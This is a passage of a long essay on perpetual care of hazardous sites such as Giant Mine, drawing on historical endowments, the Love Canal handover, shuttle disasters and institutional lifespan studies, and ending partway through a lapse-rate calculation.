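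Cabin Radio's *Oversight board says Giant Mine is putting more waste underground* reports that the research has produced glass samples with the arsenic dust locked inside, which are ready for testing in northern weather. Hundreds of recipes for arsenic cement failed, often because the blocks crumbled or leaked. The oversight board runs this work on $300,000 a year, while the whole project spent $265 million in its latest reported year. The board objects to a plan to put a new kind of waste, contaminated soil, into one of the old chambers, because that would make a permanent solution harder.

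A 2015 agreement between the governments, the city and local groups also requires a perpetual care plan. The Giant Mine Remediation Project's *Perpetual Care Plan* page compares the plan to an owner's manual for the site's future managers, with chapters on records, money, climate, emergencies and how to warn later generations. The first public session on the plan took place on June 3, 2026, according to the project's newsletter *What's happening at Giant Mine?* (2026). The first version is due by late 2027, and part of it will list decisions that have not yet been made.

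The cleanup has become far more expensive, at $4.38 billion. Cabin Radio's *How does remediating Giant Mine cost $4.38 billion?* attributes most of the increase to a bigger job, including cleaner water, more contaminated soil and filling in all the open pits. paNOW's *Canada's top five federal contaminated sites to cost taxpayers billions* (2022) reported that this figure leaves out long-term care. Twa's *Giant Mine remediation team agrees employment targets 'unrealistic'* (2026) still gave the same figure in October 2026, with work to last until at least 2038. Even the $231 million that Deloitte calculated for a care fund is only about 5 percent of the cleanup cost. Canada could afford such a fund, so the reasons it has none are mainly legal and political.

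### When the operator goes bankrupt

Regulators usually try to make mining companies pay for cleanup in advance, through a reclamation bond that the state can spend if the company goes out of business. Royal Oak's $400,000 bond was small. Pegasus Gold, another Canadian company, put up much more for its Zortman-Landusky mine in Montana and still left the public with a large bill.

The mining company Pegasus went bankrupt in the late 1990s, while acidic water loaded with metals was running from its mine into streams on the Fort Belknap reservation, home of the Aaniiih and Nakoda Nations. The company had provided every bond the state asked for, but the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, found that the bonds fell tens of millions of dollars short of the costs so far. As of about 2019, Montana was spending up to $2 million a year on the water there, with no end date. A fund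 earning 3 percent a year would need $67 million to pay $2 million a year forever.

Bonds tend to be too small because states and companies negotiate over them, and because the company has the most to gain from a low estimate. Its consultants can choose a friendlier inflation rate, for instance, or predict less acid. Some bonds contain no money at all. In Arizona, roughly $500 million of the more than $600 million in bonds that one state agency oversaw consisted of companies' guarantees of themselves or their subsidiaries. Such a guarantee is good only as long as the company is, and the state needs it when the company isn't. (The agency replied that it had never yet had to use a bond because a mining firm had gone under.)

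Jim Kuipers, a Montana mining consultant, said estimates had improved since Pegasus, but he thought as many as half of active American hardrock mines might still have inadequate bonds.

### Cemetery care funds

The most common perpetual-care funds are for cemeteries. Many American states require a cemetery to put part of each grave's price, often around 10 percent, into a trust whose income pays for mowing and repairs. If a grave sells for $2,000 and $200 goes into the trust, a 3 percent real return provides $6 a year to maintain the grave.

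That is not much, but while the cemetery is still selling graves, new sales can cover the difference. Once the cemetery fills up, sales stop and the trust has to pay for all the upkeep with no new contributions. When a cemetery association in New York State fails, the law requires the local town to take over the upkeep, so taxpayers become responsible for it, much as they did at Giant Mine.

Theft is the other problem. The owner of Hollywood Memorial Park neglected the grounds for years, and by the late 1990s about $9 million was missing from the cemetery's care fund. A new owner bought the bankrupt cemetery in 1998 for $375,000, renamed it Hollywood Forever and restored it, partly with income from film screenings on the lawn. In 2006, Michigan took control of 28 cemeteries after officials found that about $70 million was missing from trusts for graveside care and prepaid funerals.

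These thefts were easy to miss because a cemetery with an empty trust looks the same as one with a full trust until it can't pay for mowing, and most of the people who paid for the care are dead. Still, these are the notorious cases, and a great many cemeteries are still mowed.

### Chantries

Wealthy people in medieval England worried about how long their souls would spend in purgatory. To shorten that time, they could found a chantry by giving land whose rents paid a priest to say mass for them every day until the end of the world. To the founder, a chantry was a protective commitment, with a specific harm to guard against and a paid custodian.

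Some chantries failed for ordinary financial reasons. After the Black Death of 1348–49 labour became scarce, so priests could ask for higher pay (raising *C* in the formula) while many landlords' rents fell (lowering *rK*). By 1391 many endowments at St Paul's Cathedral in London were too small to support a priest, so the bishop merged them. One priest then prayed for several founders who had each paid for a separate priest.

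Acts of Parliament ended the rest. In 1545 Parliament let Henry VIII take over chantries, on the grounds that people were misusing their funds and that the king had wars to pay for. He died before he had taken many. In 1547, under his Protestant son Edward VI, a second act abolished them and condemned the belief in purgatory that had led people to found them. The traditional count of the losses is 2,374 chantries and free chapels. The Crown gave the priests pensions, promised some of the money to schools and sold much of the land.

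Better management could not have saved a chantry in 1547, because the government no longer believed that souls suffered in purgatory. A fund for containing arsenic is safer in that respect, since anyone can test the water. But the chantries were also an attractive target because they owned a lot of land and their beneficiaries, the dead, couldn't object. Any large care fund will also hold wealth for beneficiaries who can't object.

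### The waqf

The Islamic equivalent, the waqf, was bigger and lasted longer. An owner sets aside property, typically land or shops, so that its income supports a chosen purpose forever. Waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals, fountains and soup kitchens across the Middle East for over a millennium. Timur Kuran's *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) cites estimates that about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue at the end of the eighteenth century. Waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day.

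Kuran argues that the waqf's strength also ruined it. Founders used it to protect their wealth from rulers, who would hesitate to seize property that the law treated as sacred. In return, the founder had to fix the terms. The deed could specify what the waqf did, how many people it employed and what it paid them, and the caretaker had to obey. This made it harder for caretakers to divert the money, but it also stopped them from changing the service as the city changed, or from pooling the income of several small waqfs to build one large water system. Unlike a modern company or charity, the waqf had no legal personality, so nobody inside it had the general power to adapt it.

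In practice, judges let caretakers swap ruined property for something useful and grant very long leases to tenants who would repair it. Kuran accepts that people got around the rules, but he thinks this was slow and often costly, and that it worked better for changing individual properties than for changing a waqf's whole purpose. Some waqfs held cash, which managers lent at interest despite religious objections. These were more flexible but not obviously more durable. The economic historian Murat Çizakça found that only about a fifth of the cash waqfs he traced in the Ottoman city of Bursa lasted more than a century.

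Modern states also took control of waqfs or abolished them, despite their sacred status. After Greece became independent, its government seized waqf land that made up about a third of the country. From 1826 the Ottoman sultan put major waqfs under a central ministry, which kept part of their income. Later in the century, new municipal governments began to take over services that waqfs had provided. In 1952 Egypt abolished waqfs set up to benefit families. Many charitable waqfs survive, usually under state supervision and with boards that can change how they operate.

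### Franklin's 200-year trusts

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loan funds meant to last 200 years rather than forever. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent interest to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Each borrower would repay a tenth of the loan every year, and the city would lend the money out again. Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after 100 years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep the rest in the fund for another century, when he expected it to reach about £4 million.

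The £131,000 is 1,000 × 1.05^100, which assumes that every pound is always on loan and every borrower repays. Some borrowers didn't repay. Worse, apprenticeship declined in the nineteenth century, and fewer people qualified for a loan or wanted one on those terms. Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance company, which gave the fund safe returns but did little for young tradesmen.

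When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia more than $2 million. Both fell short of Franklin's target, which was about $18 million for each city at the exchange rate of his day. But each fund had started with £1,000, then worth about $4,400, so both had grown enormously, even after inflation. Boston had also already used part of its money to help found a technical school that still exists.

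Franklin's trusts were a partial success. The money survived for 200 years, through a civil war and the Great Depression, but the original service faded within a few decades. A care fund has a harder task because it must pay for upkeep every year from the start, and people could be poisoned if it runs short. Franklin's trusts mostly had to grow, so they could have a bad decade without putting anyone in that danger.

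### What the law does with old promises

Franklin could tie up money for two centuries because he gave it to a public purpose. For private trusts, English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, starting with a 1682 case, to stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely. In its classic form, the rule makes a future interest in property valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. In practice, this gave founders about a century at most.

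The fear of dead hands grew when the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797. He left most of a fortune of more than £600,000 to pile up untouched until all his sons and grandsons then living had died, and people calculated that it might reach tens of millions. Parliament was alarmed enough to limit such accumulations in 1800. By the time his heirs received the money in the 1850s, lawyers' fees and poor management had left little more than the original sum. (Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule for private trusts.)

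Charitable trusts can last forever, but the distinction between charitable and private trusts is sometimes surprising. In England, a trust to maintain a whole churchyard is charitable and can be perpetual, while a trust to maintain one person's grave is private and usually has to end after 21 years. A 1970 law gives families an alternative by allowing a burial authority to contract to maintain a grave for up to 99 years.

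A trust that lasts forever will eventually have a purpose that makes no sense. Courts deal with this through cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". If the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, and the founder had a broader charitable aim, a judge can redirect the money to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson of Boston, for example, left $10,000 to build public feeling against slavery. When a Massachusetts court ruled on his relatives' challenge in 1867, slavery was already illegal, so the court sent the money to help formerly enslaved people. An Ottoman judge would have had much more difficulty redirecting a waqf (an Islamic endowment) in this way.

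Courts don't change a trust's terms merely because its money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares for the benefit of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. When the shares turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby. It abandoned the attempt in 1986, after a long trial in which the court held that inefficiency did not justify the change.

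This strictness helps a fund that pays to treat poisoned water, because the fund's purpose stays possible and necessary as long as the poison remains, so a judge would have no grounds to redirect the money. A legislature can redirect it without such grounds, as the dissolution of the chantries showed. The Canadian government had a point when it said that it couldn't bind its successors, but the Review Board pointed out that its own powers came from land claims agreements with Indigenous peoples, which are binding commitments that a government had made.

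## Why does upkeep lapse, and what have lasting custodians done differently?

A court can hold a fund to its purpose, but a commitment also needs people to inspect the pumps and do the other upkeep long after everyone who agreed to it has died. In a 1995 working paper, Todd La Porte, who later sat on the 2003 stewardship committee, and Ann Keller tried to work out what would make an organisation keep doing this. *Public Administration Review* published the paper the next year as *Assuring Institutional Constancy*.

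### Institutional constancy

La Porte and Keller judge institutional constancy by whether an organisation keeps achieving what it agreed to, in the spirit of its original bargain with the public.

A constant agency, unlike an inert one, changes its habits when that is needed to keep getting the same results. If the groundwater under a waste site starts to flow in a new direction, a constant agency drills new wells, while an inert one goes on sampling the old ones.

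Constancy matters most where government can't learn by trial and error. Normally, when a government program hurts people, they complain, and officials or legislators change it. This only works if the harm appears soon enough for someone to trace it to its cause and fix it. Skimping on the seal of a waste trench saves money immediately, but the trench might not poison anyone for three generations. By then the people who sealed it are dead, and their successors may have sealed hundreds more in the same way.

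The public therefore can't judge such an organisation by its results so far, and needs other grounds for trusting it. La Porte and Keller suggested several, some of which concern the will to keep the commitment. The organisation should adopt the commitment as a formal goal, its leaders should keep reminding staff of it, and its culture should make people feel bound by what their predecessors promised. Outside regulators and citizens' groups should also push hard for the commitment to be kept.

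An organisation needs the capacity to keep a commitment as well as the will. Its staff need the skills to do the work and rewards for doing it, and it needs money to pass knowledge from one generation of staff to the next. It also needs analysts who study how today's decisions will affect people much later. It must be able to catch early signs of failure, with some assurance that someone will then repair the damage.

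These are hypotheses more than findings, since hardly anyone had studied the question. They also shift part of the problem to regulators and citizens' groups, who have to stay interested for as long as the hazard lasts.

### When nothing goes wrong

Years without an accident make vigilance look unnecessary, as Kneese feared. Its cost still appears in every budget, so officials who are short of money cut its funding. Nothing goes wrong for a while, so the cut looks wise.

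New York City let its tuberculosis control lapse in the 1970s, after cases had fallen for decades. Curing the disease takes months of antibiotics, and patients who stop early can fall ill again with a drug-resistant strain, so a city needs clinics that keep track of them. The federal government stopped earmarking money for tuberculosis in 1972, and the city closed clinics during its financial crisis a few years later. Between 1978 and 1992, annual cases nearly tripled, to 3,811. The physicians Karen Brudney and Jay Dobkin followed patients discharged from Harlem Hospital in 1988 and found that 89 percent never completed their treatment.

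HIV and homelessness were also making people more vulnerable, so the cuts were not the only cause. The city then hired health workers to watch patients take their pills, and cases fell by 21 percent in two years. New York could recover because the disease came back within about a decade, while many people still knew how to run a tuberculosis clinic. Problems at a waste site might take much longer to appear.

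### Love Canal

A warning can also get lost when a hazard passes to a new custodian. Love Canal is the standard example, though the school board there did hear the warning. The fullest account of the handover is in *United States v. Hooker Chemicals & Plastics Corp* (U.S. District Court, W.D. New York, 1994), a ruling on whether the chemical company Hooker should pay punitive damages to New York State.

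Hooker first offered the board the land for use only as a park, beside a school on neighbouring land. If the board used it for anything else, Hooker would get it back. The board refused because looking after parks wasn't its job. Hooker then dropped the condition and put a warning in the deed instead.

Under the deed of April 1953, the school board acknowledged that chemical waste filled the land "in whole or in part", accepted all the risk and gave up any right to sue. Later buyers were supposed to get the land on the same terms. As written, these terms did more to protect Hooker than to protect the neighbours. Hooker also told the board not to dig and to keep the waste covered. But Jerome Wilkenfeld, a Hooker engineer, knew of no attempt to find out whether a school board could look after a chemical dump. Leonard Bryant, who later ran the company, testified that he and his colleagues knew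 "the safe thing to do was keep it away from everybody forever".

The details went missing almost at once. In January 1954, builders digging the school's foundations hit two pits of chemical waste that were not on Hooker's map, and the architect learned that nobody had recorded exactly where they were. The builders moved the school about 85 feet. (Popular accounts often put the finished school on top of the waste, but it stood beside the pits.)

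Hooker had also buried more than 6,000 tons of a white, chalky residue from making the pesticide lindane. The company knew the residue was highly toxic, but never explained this to the board or the neighbours. In 1972, several girls burned their eyes and faces after using lumps of dried waste as chalk on a sidewalk.

The general warning lasted longer. In November 1957 the board was considering selling part of the land for housing, and Hooker sent a lawyer to two meetings to argue against it. Five members had been on the board in 1953, yet one of them still told a newspaper, "There's something fishy someplace. Now they tell us it shouldn't be used." The board thanked Hooker for its advice and soon sold the southern end of the site to a private buyer.

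In 1968, state contractors building a highway also hit some of the waste, and most of what they dug up went to another landfill. Officials considered the soil there impervious, as Hooker had once considered the clay at Love Canal, but that landfill leaked too.

The detailed knowledge needed to act on the warning was lost in the handover, and so was the power to enforce it, since Hooker had given up its right to take the land back. So the board members who ignored the warning in 1957 had not simply forgotten it. An AI agent that takes over another's work can inherit its errors in a similar way. By the trial in the 1990s, none of the transfer's negotiators was available to testify, and the judge could not reconstruct what they had told each other.

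The judge found Hooker negligent on several occasions, but not reckless enough for punitive damages. The deed did not save the company from the cost of the cleanup. Hooker was liable for a public nuisance even though it had given notice of the waste, according to ELR's *United States v. Hooker Chems. & Plastics Corp* (1989), a legal publisher's summary of an earlier ruling. In 1995 its successor, Occidental, agreed to pay the federal government $129 million, the U.S. Department of Justice announced.

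### Knowledge that retires

On the day of the first 1957 meeting, Hooker sent two men to Love Canal to map the waste. One of them, the head of the yard department, had to rely on his memory of where the waste was. If he had retired a year earlier, Hooker might have had nothing better than the map that had missed the pits.

Most organisations depend on people like him. Samo Burja, who studies how civilisations work, told a workshop at the Long Now Foundation that institutions would fall apart if they had only publicly visible knowledge. (The foundation is building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years and wants to create an institution that lasts as long.) Knowledge that isn't public leaves with the staff, and people may not notice the loss until they need it.

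In the 2000s, the United States was refurbishing its W76 nuclear warheads and needed a classified material codenamed Fogbank that it had last made in the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process cost $69 million and delayed the program by about a year.

Even then, the new material came out wrong. Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later explained that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even thorough exit interviews could not have recorded it. If the plant had never stopped making the material, someone would probably have noticed the problem in the first batch made with the cleaner ingredient.

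### Challenger and Columbia

Standards can also slip so gradually that nobody decides to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process after studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but on some early flights it did and eroded the rubber. Engineers would work out what had gone wrong, make a fix and formally accept the remaining risk. Hond (2025) explains in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA came to see the O-ring problem as acceptable because the shuttle kept coming back.

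The design originally allowed for no O-ring damage, but at each review the engineers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted before. In the hours before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned that cold weather made the O-rings dangerous. They didn't have enough data to convince NASA's managers.

Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. It is hard to stop because nobody has to break a rule. Every decision goes through the proper review, and each one looks reasonable compared with the one before.

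In 2003 something similar happened to Columbia. A piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing seven more people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission. On a tenth of the flights with visible evidence, the foam came from the same part of the tank as the piece that destroyed Columbia.

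Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was experimental. Every flight had anomalies, so eroded seals and falling foam didn't stand out as signs of danger. The Columbia investigators also blamed years of "resource constraints", in a passage quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

Columbia supports Vaughan's theory less than it seems to, because she wrote most of the investigators' chapter on the subject herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history. Still, the long record of falling foam is independent of her account.

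Routine inspections could slip in the same way. A growing number of Superfund reviews were overdue in 1999, and once most reviews are late, another late one is unlikely to alarm anybody.

### When staff know the rule but not the reason

Organisations write procedures so that upkeep doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But new staff can learn a procedure without learning the reason for it, and then they can't tell when following it has become dangerous.

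On February 14, 2014, a drum of nuclear waste burst in the deep repository in New Mexico and released plutonium and americium. The waste, which came from Los Alamos, contained nitrate salts. These can make other materials burn fiercely, so the packers had to add an absorbent that wouldn't react with them. Cat litter made from minerals would have been suitable, but the written procedure mistakenly called for an "organic" absorbent instead of an inorganic one, and the packers used litter made from wheat. The wheat reacted with the salts and the drum overheated. The repository stopped accepting waste for about three years.

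The packers had followed their instructions. Anyone who understood why the litter was there would have had a reason to object, but they would also have needed to feel able to speak up. *Relaxed vigilance*, a paper on health care, warns that when staff are defensive or silent, an organisation can look vigilant while no longer getting the information it needs.

### War

A custodian can also lose control of a site even if it does everything right. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant on February 24, 2022, the first day of their full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The staff on duty had to keep working for almost four weeks before others could relieve them. For several days in March, the site had no outside electricity.

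The spent fuel there had been cooling for more than 20 years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that the pool water could remove its heat without power. A long power cut would have been much more dangerous if the fuel had been as fresh as that in Unit 4 at Fukushima.

War can damage even safeguards that need little attention. In February 2025 a drone tore a hole in the steel arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. The arch was supposed to last 100 years and had been in place for just over eight.

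A revolution or a long war is particularly bad for upkeep because it can interrupt funding, scatter staff, destroy records and silence outside monitors at once. A custodian that could cope with any one of these might not cope with all of them together.

### Expected and unexpected trouble

Good monitoring could catch many of these lapses early. However, Goble, Bier and Renn (2018) argue in *Two types of vigilance are essential to effective hazard management* that a custodian needs two kinds of vigilance that are hard to combine. It must watch for trouble it expects, such as a failing pump or a rising arsenic level, while also noticing trouble that nobody has thought of.

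Wilkenfeld's visit to Love Canal in 1954 shows the difference. The builders had found black water around the school's new foundations and were afraid it would eat into them. Wilkenfeld tasted the water, told them it probably wouldn't damage the foundations, and left. The builders had asked only about the foundations, and nobody seems to have asked what the water might do to children.

To watch for expected trouble, staff have to focus on agreed measurements and thresholds, which makes it harder to step back, question those measures and notice trouble they don't cover. An inspector with 40 boxes to tick has little time for a strange smell that isn't on the checklist. But if staff investigate every strange smell, they fall behind on the checklist, and after enough false alarms their colleagues stop listening. NASA engineers carefully studied the damage to the space shuttle's O-rings after each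 flight, which probably helped to convince people that the problem was under control.

Even routine watching is hard to keep up. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review of research on attention, cites a study in which people became 15 percent worse at detecting targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Half an hour in a laboratory is very different from a career at a waste site, but both involve a lot of waiting for something that rarely happens.

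One answer is to give the two jobs to different people. La Porte and Keller's outside watchdogs seem well suited to looking for the unexpected, because they don't have to accept the custodian's assumptions. The medical checks on the Bikini islanders did something similar by showing that the dietary rules weren't working. Goble and colleagues think various arrangements could help, but that keeping up both kinds of vigilance will always take effort.

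### The shrine at Ise

People who hope upkeep can last often mention Ise, Japan's most important Shinto shrine. Every 20 years, carpenters build a new copy of its main buildings on an empty plot next to the old ones. Priests then move the sacred objects across, and workers take the old buildings down. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the 62nd in 2013. The shrine wouldn't last long without this work, because its buildings are plain cypress with thatched roofs, and their posts stand directly in the soil, where they rot.

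The interval is about right for passing on skills. A carpenter can help as a beginner in his twenties, take charge in his forties and advise in his sixties. Craftsmen also remake the shrine's swords, textiles and other treasures, so weavers and metalworkers get the same practice.

However, regular rebuilding stopped when the money ran out during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The outer shrine had no regular rebuilding between 1434 and 1563, and the inner shrine had none between 1462 and 1585. Buddhist nuns collected donations to restart the work, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi later contributed. By then, nobody who had worked on the previous rebuilding was still alive, and architectural historians think some details of the design changed.

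The most famous example of endless upkeep lapsed for more than a century. It could recover because the gap did little harm except to the buildings, whereas a century without pumping at Giant Mine would let the arsenic out.

### The Dutch water boards

The Dutch water boards are a better comparison because they protect people from a real danger. Some date back to the thirteenth century or earlier. Each landowner behind a dike had to maintain a stretch of it. Officials inspected the dike several times a year and fined anyone whose stretch was in poor condition. In some places, a farmer who couldn't keep up the work had to stick his spade in the dike and give up his land to whoever pulled it out.

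Later, most boards replaced this labour with a tax. They still collect their own taxes and hold their own elections, so the people who benefit from the dikes pay for them and have a say in how the board runs them. People had an even stronger incentive when they maintained the dikes themselves, because they lived behind them and risked being flooded if they did the work badly.

This wasn't enough to prevent the flood of 1953. The Netherlands then had more than 2,500 water boards, many of them small and short of money, and engineers had already warned that some dikes in the southwest were too low. An annual inspection can show that a dike is in good repair, but not that it is high enough for a storm worse than any in living memory. The system lasted with a lot of help from the national government, which built the Delta Works barriers after the flood, and with mergers that eventually cut the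 number of boards to 21.

### Twelve very old organisations

Hanusch and Biermann (2019), in *Deep-time organizations*, compared 12 organisations, each among the oldest of its kind, including Sweden's central bank, the Catholic Church, the Imperial House of Japan and a cricket club. They drew 12 design principles from the comparison, and called them "initial" and in need of more research.

Florian Jehn describes the principles in a summary of the study for people in the effective altruism movement. The organisations tended to have elite support from the beginning, maintain close ties to a state and be based in a safe place (four of the 12 are in the United Kingdom). They also tended to keep a narrow focus, restrict their membership and have a near-monopoly. All of them supplied a basic need, such as medical care, or something spiritual.

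These organizations survived disasters in different ways. Hamburg's fire insurer, the Hamburger Feuerkasse, nearly went bankrupt after a huge fire and survived on a large government loan. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese building firm, was hired to rebuild its buildings when wars destroyed them.

Ise, the water boards and these 12 organisations differ widely in size and structure, but most of them do their main work often, for people who would quickly notice if it stopped. Frequent practice would help with several of the causes of lapse, though Hanusch and Biermann don't list it as a principle. It maintains skills and exposes mistakes while someone can still correct them. People who benefit now are willing to pay, and they complain when the service gets worse. The organisation therefore gets the quick feedback that La Porte and Keller thought was lacking for long-lived hazards.

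A sealed waste site has little of either, because it needs little day-to-day work and most of the people it protects haven't been born. Giant Mine is better off in one respect, because workers have to treat its water constantly, which should keep their skills fresh. Jobs that come up once every few decades, like replacing the thermosyphons, are probably easier to forget.

### Organisations that did the same things and failed

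Studying only the organisations that survived is a risky way to learn why they lasted. If most organisations that vanished also had frequent practice and satisfied customers, those traits would not explain why the others lasted. Jehn points out that a different set of old organisations might have shown different patterns. The Long Now Foundation found that some of the longest-lived organisations, including the Catholic Church, offer some of the fewest lessons for others because their circumstances were so unusual.

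A fairer test is to follow a whole group of organisations from birth. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tracked 63 US federal bodies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and more than half had lasted 12 years or less. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 15 percent of the government agencies he studied disappeared between 1923 and 1973, but most of those agencies performed core functions of the state. David Lewis found that fewer than 40 percent of 426 federal organisations that existed in 1946 were still there in 1997.

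The founders' choices seem to have affected how long New Deal bodies lasted. Those created by law lasted an average of 37 years, against 23 for the rest, and those outside the existing bureaucracy lasted an average of 36 years, against 23 for those inside it. Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design changed as an organisation aged, and concluded that the ability to adapt was as important as design.

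However, the end of an organisation is not always a lapse. Eight of the New Deal bodies were set up for Depression relief, so it makes sense that they lasted only about eight years on average. In 1995, Congress stopped funding the US Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century. The bureau closed within three months, but its research on miners' safety moved to another agency. Boin and colleagues also didn't measure how often each body practised its main task or who benefited from it, so we can't learn from their study whether those traits help.

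The evidence on what lasting custodians have done differently comes only from individual cases, and several of them are discouraging. In the ninth century, the Japanese shrines of Sumiyoshi, Katori and Kashima had a 20-year rebuilding cycle like Ise's, but all three gave it up. Ise, which kept its cycle, had the same religion and similar carpentry, but it was also the shrine of the emperor's divine ancestor, so a powerful patron may have mattered more than the practice of rebuilding.

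The Grote Waard, a large reclaimed area in Holland, had dike officials and landowners' duties much like those elsewhere. In 1421 a storm broke through dikes that people had neglected during years of factional fighting. Another flood in 1424 undid the repairs, and much of the land stayed under water. Istanbul's waqf kitchens had daily practice and many hungry beneficiaries, but neither stopped the state from taking control of the larger waqfs. Even Kongō Gumi, after more than 1,400 years of building temples, ran into debt and became a subsidiary of another company in 2006.

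These cases suggest that frequent practice and having people who benefit now help mainly against the slow causes of lapse, such as forgetting, complacency and slipping standards. The custodians that survived war, debt or a government with other plans mostly had a powerful patron or good luck, and a new custodian can't count on either.

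## How long can a maintained protection be expected to last?

How long a maintained protection can be expected to last depends on its lapse rate, the chance per year that its upkeep stops or fails. Nobody seems to have measured this rate properly for waste sites, but researchers can count how often custodians come to an end. The nearest substitutes are therefore studies of how long companies, constitutions and states last.

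### Companies, constitutions and states

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed about 26,500 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

The researchers estimated that the companies had a half-life of 10 to 12 years, depending on the method. They included the almost 7,000 companies that were still alive at the end, counting each as having lived at least as long as its record. The simplest method divides the number of deaths by the total years that all the companies lived, which gives a death rate of 5.8 percent a year. Leaving out the survivors biases the half-life down to about 7 years, just as a study of people born since 1950 would underestimate lifespans if it looked only at those who have already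 died.

The death rate of firms was lower in the first few years and then stayed roughly the same as they aged, even though young firms are inexperienced and old ones accumulate rules.

Assuming a constant death rate over long periods is risky, though. At 10 percent a year, a rounder figure that Daepp and colleagues also use, 4.5 companies in 100,000 would last a century. At 5.8 percent, an estimate from the same data, about 300 would, almost 70 times as many. At the 10 percent rate, none of 100 million companies would last two centuries, yet Kongō Gumi lasted more than fourteen. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* reports that 19 of 1,513 companies in Britain survived the 70 years from 1948. A constant ten-year half-life would have left about 12.

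National constitutions do better. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that half of them live more than nineteen years. The yearly risk of replacement climbs to about 27 in 1,000 at age 15, then falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. In *Are Constitutions like Marriage* (2009), Elkins points out that Norwegian divorces follow a similar curve, with a peak after six years. (The figures for constitutions don't quite fit together. Even at 27 in 1,000 every year, losing half of them would take more than 25 years, so the researchers probably smoothed or adjusted the curve.)

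The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted 100 years. This makes constitutions look more fragile than they are, because many of the 900 are still in force and are less than 100 years old.

The average risk can fall with age even if constitutions don't get stronger. Suppose half of all custodians have a constant lapse rate of 10 percent a year and the other half 1 percent. The average starts at 5.5 percent. After thirty years, most of the weak custodians have lapsed, and the average among the survivors is about 1.5 percent.

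In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states from a span of five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, so a state aged 500 seems to have been at no greater risk than one aged 200. Some states lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, roughly doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains.

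None of these studies measured whether the company, constitution or state was still doing its original job. About 45 percent of the company deaths were mergers or acquisitions, after which the work may well have continued, and only 8 percent were bankruptcies or liquidations. But Norway's constitution has lasted two centuries partly because it is so easy to change, according to Ginsburg and Melton, and New York City survived the 1970s while its tuberculosis control lapsed. A protection's lapse rate could therefore be lower or higher than its custodian's death rate, though a higher rate seems more likely if the commitment has to stay the same for centuries.

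### A constant lapse rate

The simplest assumption is that the lapse rate never changes. A custodian with a lapse rate of *a* gets through one year with probability 1 − *a*, and through *t* years with probability

(1 − *a*)^*t*

| Lapse rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 4.3 in 100,000 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 4.5 in 100,000 |
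| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If custodians failed at a rate of 1 percent a year, only 37 percent would last a century, and about 4 in 100,000 would last a millennium. That assumption is generous, because 1 percent is half the failure rate of a 50-year-old constitution.

The repository in New Mexico has to isolate its waste for 10,000 years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, a custodian could lapse only about once every 95,000 years, a rate some 1,900 times lower than the constitution's. Waste that is dangerous mainly because of caesium-137 needs about 300 years of care. A 90 percent chance of lasting 300 years requires a rate of about one lapse every 2,800 years, which is still 57 times lower than the constitution's.

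### Two custodians and a repair

These calculations count the first lapse as the end of the protection, which is too pessimistic. The Long Now Foundation concluded from its workshop that a lasting system has to be able to fail in small ways and recover.

Suppose two custodians look after the same hazard and either can do the whole job alone. The protection fails only when neither is working. A working custodian lapses at rate *a*, and a lapsed one returns to work at rate *b*, so a lapse lasts 1/*b* years on average. Let *T* be the average time until the protection fails, starting with both custodians working.

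The first lapse comes after 1/(2*a*) years on average, because either custodian can have it. The wait for the next event averages 1/(*a* + *b*) years. That event is either a lapse by the remaining custodian, which ends the protection, or a completed repair, which puts everything back to the start. The repair comes first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), so

*T* = 1/(2*a*) + 1/(*a* + *b*) + *T* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

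and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (3*a* + *b*) / (2*a*²)

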